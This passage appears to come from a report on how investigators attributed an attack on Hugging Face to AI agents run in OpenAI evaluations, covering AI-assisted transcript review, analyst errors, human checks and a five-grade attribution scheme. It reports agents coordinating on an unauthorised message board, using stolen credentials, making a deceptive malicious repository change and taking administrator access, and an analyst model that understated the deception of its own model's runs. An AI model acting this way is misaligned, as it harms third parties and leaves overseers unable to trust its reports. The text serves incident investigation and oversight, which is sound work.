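The test would still have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board, because both the messages and the larger set of transcripts came from a search centred on that board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the package repository. The investigators considered this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. They also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unedited, because they could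 request data but not retrieve it themselves.

### Letting models read the evidence

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of model time, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was five million, a person reading at an ordinary pace would need about 160 working years to read them all. The investigators could not have covered this material in six days without AI analysts. Hugging Face also reports that its analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

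Safety filters hindered both investigations. Hugging Face first tried hosted commercial models, which refused to process real attack commands because their filters couldn't tell a responder from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The METR and Redwood team had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume their tools will work on real attack material. A company should test its tools on such material beforehand, preferably with a model it can run itself.

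The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Many claims from an open-ended search for interesting behaviour also turned out to be unfounded when someone checked them. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings, so the investigators could not check everything. They admit that they had to defer substantially to the analysts.

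More troublingly, an analyst model might shield the agents it reviews. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed some runs of its own model, it understated the deception in the malicious change to a Hugging Face repository. The investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem because the other agents had approved the change.

This could be bad judgment with no intent to protect anyone. But the investigators worried that reading about agents working together might encourage the analyst to side with them. Either way, the attribution is wrong because the report leaves out or softens what a run did.

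Using a model from another developer reduces the risk, though different models can share the same weakness. A better approach is to have two different models analyse the same transcripts separately and a person examine the cases where they disagree. Investigators can also slip in transcripts in which they know an agent falsified something. If a model misses several of these, its failure to find falsification in the rest is weak evidence that there was none.

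### What a person has to check

People can't read everything, so they should concentrate on the points where an error would change a finding or harm someone.

The simplest check is to compare the number of files the analyst received with the number it processed, and any difference needs an explanation. This would probably have exposed the incomplete chart early.

A person should also open the original record behind every finding that names a run, an employee or a motive, and read enough of the surrounding text to understand it, because even an accurate quotation can be misread. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" on the message board for a stage of a large project. They learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

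A person also needs to read some of the transcripts in which the analyst found nothing. If they read 50 at random and find no missed cases, the analyst could still have missed something in up to about 6% of all such transcripts. This check gives only weak assurance, but it doesn't depend on the analyst's own judgment.

A person should decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accuse anyone. An AI analyst can collect arguments for and against, but the person who signs the report must be able to explain the conclusion without relying on the analyst's summary.

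### Five grades of attribution

"Attributing" an attack can mean anything from linking it to a company's models to finding the exact command. A report would be clearer if it graded each finding.

| Grade | What the finding identifies | Evidence it needs | Example from this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model family | A link to systems where only that family was running | No separate finding at this grade, because OpenAI could identify the models |
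| 2 | Exact model and settings | Records of the version and configuration in use when the action took place | The different model that OpenAI identified behind the takeover on 19 July |
| 3 | Group of runs | An account, credential or evaluation that only those runs shared | The ExploitGym evaluation behind the alert of 27 June |
| 4 | Probable run | A name, key or other context that fits one run, but no record of the action itself | Most of the six sampled messages without an exact match |
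| 5 | Exact run | The action in the run's transcript, and a matching artifact or outside log | The 93 sampled messages |

The grades run from broad to narrow, but investigators may reach them in a different order. For example, an evaluation can include runs of two models, so grade 3 doesn't always establish the exact model. If the agent could have falsified the transcript, the transcript alone is not enough for grade 5. For the 93 messages, the investigators had both the tool call in the transcript and the message on the board.

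A stable pseudonym, even one with a valid signature, does not identify the run behind it. CDA23, the agent that introduced signatures on the message board, signed 90 messages by the end of 13 July, but the investigators never found its transcript. These messages therefore deserve no more than grade 3.

The responsible organisation needs a separate entry, because investigators may learn it before or after they identify the runs. On 20 July, OpenAI had good reason to believe its models were involved, although nobody had yet traced most of the actions to individual runs. Naming the operator doesn't settle legal blame. Schneier asks why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main US law on computer crime, and even with a perfect log, a court would still have to decide what the company intended.

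Two events can also share a source without being part of the same incident. In May, OpenAI's agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials in a research workload unrelated to the July attack. Both events involved the same company, target and type of credential, but OpenAI found no evidence of a connection. An investigator who relied on those similarities alone could easily have dated the start of the attack two months too early.

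Each grade should come with a level of confidence, the main gap, and the evidence that would change the finding. For the administrator access on 19 July, a short statement might read: "OpenAI has identified the exact model. The access came from agents in one evaluation run, which used key material left by earlier agents. The individual agents have not been identified, but transcripts from that day, checked against the repository's access log, could identify them." The outside investigators did not have those transcripts, because 19 July fell outside the period OpenAI had set for them.
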